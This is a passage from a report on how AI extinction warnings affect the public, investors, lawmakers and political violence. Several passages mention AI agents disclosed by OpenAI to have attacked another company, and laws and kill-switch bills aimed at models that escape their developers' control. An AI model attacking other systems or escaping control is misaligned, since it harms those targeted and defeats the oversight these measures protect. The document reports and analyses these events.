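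Newport suggests several motives for the warnings. They make the technology seem important, help to recruit engineers who think in these terms, and may encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow. But he gives most weight to the culture of Silicon Valley, where people have talked about machines replacing humanity for so long that the idea sounds normal to them. He doubts that the companies are playing "some grand game of 4D chess", since they "terrified the whole country". Ball likewise thinks the industry's leaders have come to believe their own myth.

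The more careful versions of the charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms or advertise the technology concern a warning's effect on its audience, and they can hold even if nobody is lying. A professor with nothing to sell can have that effect as easily as a chief executive. Proof that a speaker is sincere therefore does not answer the charge, nor would proof that a company wanted to profit from a warning show that it did.

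### Does danger make AI look better?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an extinction warning makes people trust AI more, buy more of it or invest in it. Hoes and Gilardi came closest, finding that catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. This supports part of the charge that extinction warnings advertise AI. But the charge also assumes that people who see AI as dangerous will therefore think it is good at useful tasks such as accounting, which the published ratings do not cover. In the May experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also asked how powerful AI was in general, which is closer to what the charge assumes, but their main article does not report the result.

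Short messages can change what people think AI can do. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 470 people to watch a video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models could remember things or have intentions, and a second experiment with 604 people confirmed this. The effects on how much people relied on a model's answers were less straightforward. A warning about machines rebelling might similarly persuade people that AI has intentions without making them want to use it.

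Fear seems more likely to put ordinary customers off AI than to attract them. Fortune (2024) covered research on why shoppers are less inclined to buy a product when its description mentions AI. Dogan Gursoy, one of the researchers, attributed this partly to fear of AI taking over humanity, but that is his interpretation, and shoppers also worry about their privacy. In the German experiments by Silva Luna and colleagues, it was the story about progress that made readers trust AI more.

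AI companies' paid advertising suggests they know that warnings of extinction don't sell their products. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found that they emphasise efficiency and empowering people who run businesses. Some show AI organising a book club or helping with a eulogy. If the threat of extinction sold subscriptions, one would expect the commercials to allude to it.

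AI's reputation has worsened. Moneywise cites a Gallup study in which 48 per cent of Generation Z workers said that AI's risks in the workplace outweigh its benefits, apparently up 11 points from a year earlier. In an ABC poll, most Americans said that AI was bad for society. Extinction warnings are only one possible cause, alongside electricity bills, suicides linked to chatbots and fear of unemployment, and the Gallup question was about work rather than human survival. But it is hard to call the warnings good publicity when the public likes the product less and, as Engagious found, conservatives do not find the executives who issue them convincing.

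Newport's account fits this reading. He says company heads spent months predicting the end of white-collar jobs, but several softened or withdrew the prediction when OpenAI and Anthropic began talking to bankers about selling shares. If his chronology is right, they had concluded that alarm about jobs was bad for business. He adds that they then talked more about self-improving superintelligence, so perhaps they thought alarm about that was harmless or useful.

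The charge that extinction warnings advertise AI is more plausible for investors than for shoppers. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) reports a view that existential risk counts in the companies' favour, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. An analyst in the article also welcomed the publicity just before a sale of shares, but another source cautioned that investors were "all over the map". These are opinions about how investors reason, and nobody has shown that investment followed a warning.

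Frightening stories about AI can move share prices, at least briefly. In February 2026 a memo predicting economic disaster from AI circulated among investors, and shares in companies it mentioned, including Uber and Mastercard, fell by 4 per cent or more, according to Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026). IBM's shares fell by 13 per cent that week after Anthropic announced a product for old computer code. Both times investors sold shares in companies they expected AI to hurt, but this does not show that they moved the money into companies that make AI.

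A warning can also cost a company sales. According to Newport's interviewer on PBS, Anthropic told the White House in 2026 that its Mythos model was dangerous, and by June the administration had barred foreign nationals from using it. Newport thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger and brought the restriction on itself. Common Dreams reports that after Alexander Wang of Meta warned about superintelligence later that year, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

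## How do policymakers respond to extinction warnings?

Politicians have responded to extinction warnings with meetings, speeches and new institutes far more often than with binding laws. It is hard to tell how much the warnings contributed even to the nonbinding responses, because company lobbying, rivalry with China, security incidents and elections were also influencing the same officials.

### From the 2023 statement to Bletchley Park

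After the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said publicly that the government was looking at the risk "very carefully". In early June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. Only that March, his government had published a white paper promising a "pro-innovation" approach with no new legislation at first.

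Sunak cited the statement in an October speech and said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over this yet and that Britain would not rush to regulate. Instead, he announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. At Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" without mentioning extinction.

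The statement probably helped bring about the summit, but it did not start the process. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before it appeared, and the government's account of that meeting listed "existential threats" among the subjects discussed. He also wanted an international role for Britain after Brexit, which a summit gave him. It was also much easier politically than passing a law to restrict the companies he hoped to attract.

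In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, and it won that year's election. Lichtenberg reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. But the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI. More than three years after the statement, the testing institute was still the main British result.

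### "Doomer" as an argument in California

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed Senate Bill 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. Wiener wanted to prevent "critical harms", such as a weapon that killed many people or a cyberattack that caused at least $500 million in damage.

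These harms fall far short of extinction, but the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, which made it easy for opponents to connect the bill to warnings about extinction. Critics in the technology industry called its supporters doomers, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk. Opponents also had specific objections, such as that the rules would discourage companies from releasing open models, but the "doomer" label gave people a reason to distrust the bill without reading it.

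Despite the criticism, both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, shortly after saying that he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones. Although that remark resembled the critics' argument, he agreed in his veto message that California should not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and did not consider whether they were used in high-risk settings. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi had also opposed it, so the "doomer" label was at most one of several influences on his decision.

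Wiener's career did not suffer. He got a narrower law passed in 2025, and he won a seat in the US House of Representatives in November 2026 with help from the pro-regulation group Public First, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

### Paris and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration. Three days after the speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

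David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, called the donors, non-profits and researchers who warn about AI catastrophe a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase recalls President Eisenhower's warning about the military-industrial complex and suggests that people sound the alarm because they are paid to. In October 2025 Sacks also accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would favour it over smaller companies.

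Trump and Vance wanted to help American companies compete with China and resist European rules, and extinction warnings did not create that policy. Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. "Doomer" was a convenient name for people who opposed them. Vance did pay attention to the warnings, and a few months after Paris he told an interviewer that he had read Kokotajlo and others' *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* did not change what his government did.

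### Congress after Coxon's resignation

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post. He said on the television programme *The View* that he had read the whole thread and found it extremely worrying, according to Libertatea's *Avertismentul care îngrozește omenirea*, a Romanian account of reporting by the *Guardian*. He also recalled asking Elon Musk for the odds that AI would destroy humanity and being shocked when Musk answered 10 to 20 per cent.

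Senator Cruz told Politico that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots." Nellis (2026), in *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*, took this as an argument for letting the industry do whatever it wants. Nellis is a fierce critic of Cruz, whose position may be more consistent than Nellis allows. Someone can fear a technology and still conclude that their own country should build it first, and a warning that describes only the danger does not rule out that conclusion.

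The following week, Cruz told NBC News that he hoped to move a bill on catastrophic risks and had been working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune, but was unsure whether the parties could agree. SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a Korean report, relays these comments from NBC's coverage and traces the renewed talks to the Hugging Face attack.

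The attack also came before Coxon's warning in the case of Congressman Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the bill in July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Coxon's post later brought the bill publicity, and Lieu called the post exhibit number 739 in the argument for it.

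### Hinton's briefing and Sanders's bill

On 9 September, Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, was inviting senators of both parties to a private briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the announced speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

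The briefing took place a week later. When reporters asked how long Congress had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026). He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl". Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, said there were perhaps only minutes left to control AI agents in any meaningful way.

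A Nobel laureate's warning filled the room, but nearly everyone who attended was a Democrat. John Kennedy of Louisiana, the only Republican there, said that even a 1 per cent chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species would be worth taking seriously. Kennedy also asked the Senate to pass his kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual vote unless someone objects. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected, which was enough to block it.

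Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and impose prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. Companies could also be forcibly dissolved, a penalty the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

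Of these episodes, Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence comes closest to putting existential risk into a legal text. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system capable of planning "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a statement of support from a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who called "an existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path.

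Sanders had warned for years that AI would destroy jobs, harm children and concentrate power in a few hands, so he had reasons besides extinction to restrain the industry. His office justified the bill mainly by the summer's security incidents. Casar reassured voters that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT" and complained that a few billionaires were endangering everyone else. The extinction argument fitted easily into a campaign against concentrated wealth, which may help explain why it appealed to the left of the Democratic Party before other politicians took it up.

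Many Republicans reacted badly to the apocalyptic warnings, and some dismissed them as a money grab by AI companies, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). Their distrust of the companies did not make them more willing to believe the companies' employees.

### No brakes, but an accord

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected international AI regulation. The next day, the heads of two leading AI companies told the Security Council that they were willing to slow down and asked governments to agree on safety rules. But that Saturday, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

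Three days later he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The term "Super Intelligence" in its title is less dramatic than it sounds, because Trump had just proposed it as a new name for AI in general.

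The warnings may have made it harder for the White House to do nothing, but the accord was the mildest measure available. It also suited companies that wanted to look responsible and a president who could announce action five weeks before an election without restricting anyone.

### Why a warning brings both meetings and mockery

A warning that everyone might die gives busy senators a good reason to spend an hour with an expert, especially one with a Nobel Prize and nothing to sell. At first, the issue is not associated with either party and politicians only have to express concern, so senators as different as Cruz and Sanders can react to the same post without offending their supporters.

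Opponents of an AI bill could dispute the cost of audits or the definition of a covered model, but few voters will follow such a debate. An extinction warning gives opponents a simpler argument. The warning is a contested forecast, and they can present anyone who supports the bill as a believer in it, even if the bill is about cyberattacks. Calling supporters "doomers" implies that they are gullible, and the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" implies that they are also paid.

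The label "alarmist" does the most damage when a bill's supporters have used extinction language in public that critics can quote. It does less damage when people can point to an event that has already happened. Sanders could risk saying in September 2026 that he would "rather be called an alarmist" than a grandfather "asleep at the wheel" because OpenAI had by then admitted that its agents had attacked another company.

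### What research on officials shows

No published experiment appears to have tested extinction warnings on legislators. The closest is by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023), who worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislators about AI policy. They randomly varied whether the email told a story, offered expert information or only described the organisation. Stories and expert information each raised engagement, such as clicking on a link, by roughly 30 per cent. This suggests that a story can get a legislator's attention about as well as expert information can, though clicking on a link is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote.

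Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local American officials about AI in 2022 and 2023. The officials expected problems such as surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Republican support for regulation grew from a minority in 2022 to a majority in 2023. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and it is at least as likely as any warning to have caused this change.

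Contact from voters can change how legislators vote. In Michigan, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly selected state legislators to receive phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. Calls about AI may achieve less, because few people oppose action on bullying and no large industry was lobbying against the bill. Still, the experiment suggests that extinction warnings could influence legislators by persuading voters to call them.

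ControlAI says it briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and that about one in three then backed its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI. By December 2025 it counted more than 100 supporters. The statement they signed begins with a reminder that leading scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also includes praise for specialised AI's benefits to medicine and public services, which must have made it easier to sign.

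These figures show that some politicians will sign a statement that uses extinction language, but not that the briefings persuaded them to. Parliamentarians who agreed to a meeting were probably more interested than the rest of the two houses' 1,400-plus members, and some may have signed mainly because Labour had already promised such rules. ControlAI could find out more by randomly choosing whom to invite first, then comparing what the two groups said in Parliament before the second group was invited.

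American legislators also have electoral reasons for caution. Congressional staff told Punchbowl News in April 2026 that they did not expect AI to be among voters' main concerns in that year's elections. A member who supported safety rules could also attract a very well-funded opponent.

### What the campaigns paid to say

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposes strict rules. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic and its chief executive, supports them. If Public First's strategists thought that extinction warnings won votes, they had the motive and the money to put them in their ads.

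Super PACs on both sides of the AI debate generally campaigned on other subjects. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Ads funded by Leading the Future promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and a Utah Democrat as someone who "fought back against MAGA". Public First's committees likewise praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. An AI-funded ad quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, with Trump's assurance that she "will never let you down". Maloy has introduced a bill on testing AI for nuclear-related risks, but the ad's makers evidently thought Trump's praise would help her more.

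The groups wanted to elect friendly candidates, which did not require persuading anyone about AI. Their silence about AI is therefore good evidence that they expected appeals to party loyalty to win more votes. It is weaker evidence of whether an ad about AI would have done better or worse by mentioning extinction rather than jobs or children.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote the RAISE Act, which made large AI companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When he ran for Congress in a Democratic primary, Leading the Future's network claimed in its first ad against him that the law would "crush innovation", "cost New York jobs" and "fail to keep people safe", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. The ad did not argue that AI was harmless. It also claimed, inaccurately, that groups funded by the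 convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried were backing Bores. He had, however, received donations from people in the effective altruist movement, which worries about AI catastrophe and which Bankman-Fried had once supported. The network was trying to discredit him by association, much as people do when they call someone a "doomer".

Later ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that serves the immigration authorities, according to *The Influence Machine*. One of the network's backers had co-founded Palantir. The strategists apparently judged that Democrats in Manhattan cared more about deportations than about AI regulation.

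In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from official records that the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores's race, about 42 per cent of their spending on primaries. Public First outspent its opponents there by nearly two to one, but Bores still lost. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, thought the aim was to "intimidate" lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If so, it partly backfired, as the defeat mobilised supporters of regulation, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested.

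Industry groups that wanted less regulation also used fear, and evidently they too thought messages about jobs and children would work. A non-profit affiliated with Leading the Future gave social media influencers sample messages warning that if China won the AI race, it could take Americans' jobs and "personal data from me and my kids", according to a WIRED article reproduced by the Tech Oversight Project (2026).

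Candidates who attacked the industry mostly talked about money. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races in which campaigns ran ads on "tech accountability", compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. The most common themes were the cost of living, often linked to data centres, and corruption in Washington. Democrats ran these ads in more than four times as many races as Republicans did. The researchers searched for terms such as "data center", "big tech" and "kids online" but not "extinction" or "superintelligence", so their count does not measure how rare extinction ads were. They noticed a few candidates warning of AI's dangers.

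*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that anger about data centres shaped key races. In exit polls, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice. This figure is hard to compare with the 1 per cent who named technology as the country's main problem in September, because the exit pollsters mentioned AI themselves and combined it with data centres. Many of these voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

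Public First backed 17 candidates, of whom 10 won, while Leading the Future backed 48, of whom 41 won. The difference is weak evidence of how well either side's message worked, since Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. Several of its winners also disappointed it. Byron Donalds, whom it backed for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation, and Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat, said that AI "could also destroy our kids".

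In a prominent speech after his victory, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that "Tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own creation "risks human extinction". He used the warning as evidence against the people who gave it, as part of a message about inequality. Most voters may hear about extinction risk from politicians in this way, because politicians more often have reason to criticise billionaires than to discuss p(doom).

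### Which arguments became law?

American laws on AI deal with harms well short of extinction, although some of their drafters worry about it.

| Law | Main harm it addresses |
|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | Discrimination in decisions such as hiring |
| Federal Take It Down Act (2025) | Sexual images posted without consent, including AI-made ones |
| California's SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots that endanger children or encourage suicide |
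| California's SB 53 (2025) | Incidents that kill or injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Mass casualties or very large economic losses |

Congress can move quickly when a harm has victims, as it did with the Take It Down Act. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored the act after teenagers described what classmates had done to them with AI, and only two members of the House voted against it. The same two senators are now working on catastrophic risk, where they have no such witnesses. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the opposition to the ban, talked about protecting children and musicians.

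SB 53 and the RAISE Act are harder to classify. Wiener wrote SB 53 after the veto of SB 1047, and it covers models that help make biological weapons or escape their developers' control. People who fear extinction supported both laws, and might not have been organised enough to do so without years of warnings. But they asked legislators to prevent disasters defined by a specific number of deaths, which a court can count. They also accepted much weaker requirements. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had the RAISE Act softened before she signed it.

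Extinction warnings seem to have worked best on the people who draft and lobby for AI laws, who then argued for those laws by citing nearer and smaller disasters. The Sanders bill will test whether Congress accepts the argument about extinction itself. After Alexandr Wang's warning in November, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari said action "can't wait until 2027", Common Dreams reports. Even the new Democratic majority will struggle to act alone. An AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out, and Trump could veto it.

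## Do extinction warnings encourage violence?

The evidence that extinction warnings encourage violence is thin. It consists mainly of one attack in April 2026, comparisons with other violent movements, and research on related subjects. Campaigners, companies and writers on extremism have drawn very different lessons from the attack, most of them before any court had given a verdict.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

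Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set fire to an outside gate. No one was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside.

Federal prosecutors allege that a Texas man travelled to California to kill the head of an AI company (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The federal charges concern explosives and an unregistered firearm. State prosecutors also accuse him of trying to murder OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and a security guard. The state charges carry sentences of 19 years to life, and he pleaded not guilty to them on 5 May (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam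 Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026).

His public defender, Diamond Ward, has mainly disputed his intentions. She called the case "a property crime, at best", as Gold (2026) reports in *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail*, and attributed his actions to a mental health crisis. Ward also said he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. The judge at his bail hearing accepted that he might be seriously ill, but kept him in custody as a danger to the public.

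In July, Ward said that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time. His diagnosis could make him eligible for treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not yet seeking this, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. On 24 October, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported in *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) that he had pleaded not guilty to the state and federal charges.

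### What the suspect had said about extinction

Before the attack, Moreno-Gama had told reporters from the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI would probably end the human race. A Substack account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. He had also reportedly called for "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of a health insurance company.

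Police say he was carrying a document he had written, which warned of "impending extinction" and called for the killing of AI executives and investors. The authorities say he also wrote in it that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill. According to Ward, however, he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger from AI.

If the document is his, fear of extinction probably influenced his choice of target. It is much harder to say whether any warning led him to violence. Someone in a psychotic crisis may build a delusion around whatever frightens people at the time. Without AI, he might have fixed on another danger or never become violent. Extinction warnings could therefore direct some violence towards AI companies, putting the people who work there at greater risk, without increasing the total amount of violence.

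### The argument from apocalyptic belief

In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026), Abrams argues that people who believe the end is near will tolerate more risk, which makes them more willing to support or commit extreme acts to prevent it. Ordinary moral rules may seem not to apply when everyone's survival is at stake. Abrams wants AI leaders to keep disclosing the risks but avoid "doomerism" and base what they say on "facts and not fear".

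Most of the support for this argument comes from analogies. The Islamic State used an apocalyptic vision to justify its brutality, and some white supremacists attack infrastructure to hasten the collapse of society. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, spent nearly 20 years bombing people because he thought industrial technology was a disaster for humanity. Abrams also cites the Zizians, a small group with links to six deaths. The group grew out of an online community where worries about AI are common, but the case is a poor fit because none of the dead, who included a landlord and a Border Patrol agent, ran an AI company.

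These examples all come from movements that became violent, so they cannot show how often apocalyptic belief leads to violence. Many apocalyptic movements have been peaceful. William Miller's followers expected Christ to return in October 1844, and most simply waited for him. Jehovah's Witnesses expect Armageddon and refuse to serve in armies. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be about 100 million adults, almost none of whom have attacked anyone.

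A defender of the argument could reply that God is supposed to bring about most religious apocalypses, so believers have nobody to stop, whereas an AI catastrophe would be caused by people who could be identified and found. The psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 people in the United States and Canada and found that views on how soon the world would end, and on whether humans or God would end it, helped predict how people responded to global dangers, including their support for extreme action. However, these are correlations, and people can support extreme measures against a global danger without being willing to hurt someone.

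In 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe reported an experiment in which about 500 Americans read campaign messages with or without mildly violent metaphors, such as promises to "fight". The metaphors did not clearly change support for political violence on average, but they increased it among people with aggressive personalities. An extinction warning might likewise influence a few people while leaving almost everyone peaceful. But Kalmoe measured attitudes rather than behavior, and the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko have long argued that radical opinions and radical actions need separate explanations, because very few people who hold the opinions act on them.

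### How rare is violence among people who hear the warnings?

Very few of the people who fear an AI catastrophe have attacked anyone. Six months before the attack, 53 per cent of American adults surveyed by YouGov said that AI was likely to destroy humanity. That share of the adult population would be about 140 million people. If even one in a million of them had tried to kill an AI executive, there would have been about 140 attempts. The audience for extinction warnings has also grown since April, notably through Jacob Coxon's resignation post.

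But counting only attacks understates the problem. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), published in the *Wall Street Journal* in July, reported that violent threats against AI companies were rising. Five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Another man allegedly threatened employees' children as "punishment" for a theft he claimed the company had committed, which sounds more like a personal grievance than a fear of extinction.

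Concerns about extinction are not the only motive for violence against the industry. On 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis city councillor Ron Gibson while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had supported a $500 million data centre that some residents opposed because of its water and electricity use and the pollution it might cause. Police had made no arrest by late October, so the attacker's exact motive is unknown, but the note did not mention extinction.

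The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined both attacks. According to Exame, its researchers concluded that opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism, but that most of it was peaceful and the two attacks were not part of a coordinated campaign. San Francisco police were investigating in June whether Moreno-Gama had help, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), but that was only a suspicion. Gunfire was also reported near Altman's home two days after the firebombing. Police released the initial suspects, so it would be a mistake to count this as a second attack by someone afraid of AI.

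### Why one attacker cannot establish a rate

A single attack could not show whether a new campaign slogan had doubled or halved the rate of such attacks. Suppose that only one person who feared extinction attacked an AI executive in a given year. If such attacks happen independently, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about one attack every 40 years to between five and six a year, a more than 200-fold difference.

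Even a precise rate would not show that the warnings caused the violence, because that would require a comparison with similar people who heard different warnings or none. The suspect's beliefs are known in such detail because police arrested him, and nobody has looked as closely at the thousands of people who read the same book and did not become violent.

Threats are more common than attacks, so they would be more useful for research. Police and company security teams could count them every week using the same definition, and researchers could check whether they rose after major warnings. Coxon's post would be a good test because it reached a huge audience on a known date. If threats against AI companies did not rise that week, the argument that warnings encourage violence would be weaker. If they did rise, researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as people being more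 willing to report threats after the publicity.

Researchers could also compare people who have made threats with people who dislike AI companies just as much but have not. If those who made threats had read more messages saying that extinction was certain, the wording might have contributed to the threats, although violent people may also seek out such messages.

A survey experiment could test the effect of wording by showing people different warnings and asking whether violence against AI executives is ever justified. The questions would have to be very specific. Sean Westwood and colleagues showed in 2022 that vague questions and inattentive respondents had greatly inflated estimates of support for political violence in America. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in approval from 2 to 3 per cent would require about 3,800 people in each group, and the experiment would still measure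 approval of violence rather than violence itself.

### How campaigners and companies responded

Groups that warn about AI quickly condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate, according to *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an AP report republished by Newsmax. PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group but had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier. He had posted about 34 messages there, none of which explicitly called for violence, although one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

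PauseAI's code of conduct for protesters forbids violence. A rule like this can help a group exclude people who reject it, but it has less influence on someone who only reads the group's posts. Stop AI, another group committed to non-violence, said in November 2025 that one of its founders had assaulted a member. It alerted the police and AI companies because it feared he might also harm the companies' employees.

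Critics of the movement often mention a 2023 article in *Time* in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce an international agreement, and he has repeatedly rejected violence by individuals. One practical argument against such violence is that killing an executive would leave the company, its models and its competitors in place, while discrediting everyone who wants to regulate them. But a reader who remembers only the airstrike could miss the distinction between a government enforcing a treaty and an individual throwing a firebomb.

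OpenAI said that it welcomed "a good faith debate" and that violence had no place in a democracy. Its global policy chief, Chris Lehane, went further, telling the *San Francisco Standard* that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He also criticised "doomers" for their dark view of humanity. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, because it makes many people who want to regulate the company look irresponsible. That is a reason to be wary of Lehane's claim, but it doesn't make it false, and campaigners have an equally obvious interest in denying it.

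Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* replies that AI executives spread the frightening talk themselves. In 2015, Altman said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Gizmodo argues that people who hear this can either dismiss him or believe him, and that those who believe him have to ask what they can do about it. Abrams also directs most of the criticism at company heads. If extinction warnings do encourage violence, Lehane's colleagues share the responsibility with the campaigners he blames.

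### Which wording do critics object to?

Abrams objects to apocalyptic rhetoric in general, citing examples that include Altman's fairly mild remark to senators that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". A rule against such remarks would prevent almost any discussion of serious risks. The argument is more convincing against messages that present disaster as certain, blame particular people for it and offer no lawful way to prevent it.

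Certainty that AI will kill everyone can make any harm seem acceptable, because a person who holds it may feel there is nothing left to lose. This reasoning falsely assumes that an attack would prevent the disaster, but a frightened person may not question that assumption. Someone who thinks the chance is 10 per cent has reason to want strict laws, but also has to consider that an attack would probably harm people for nothing.

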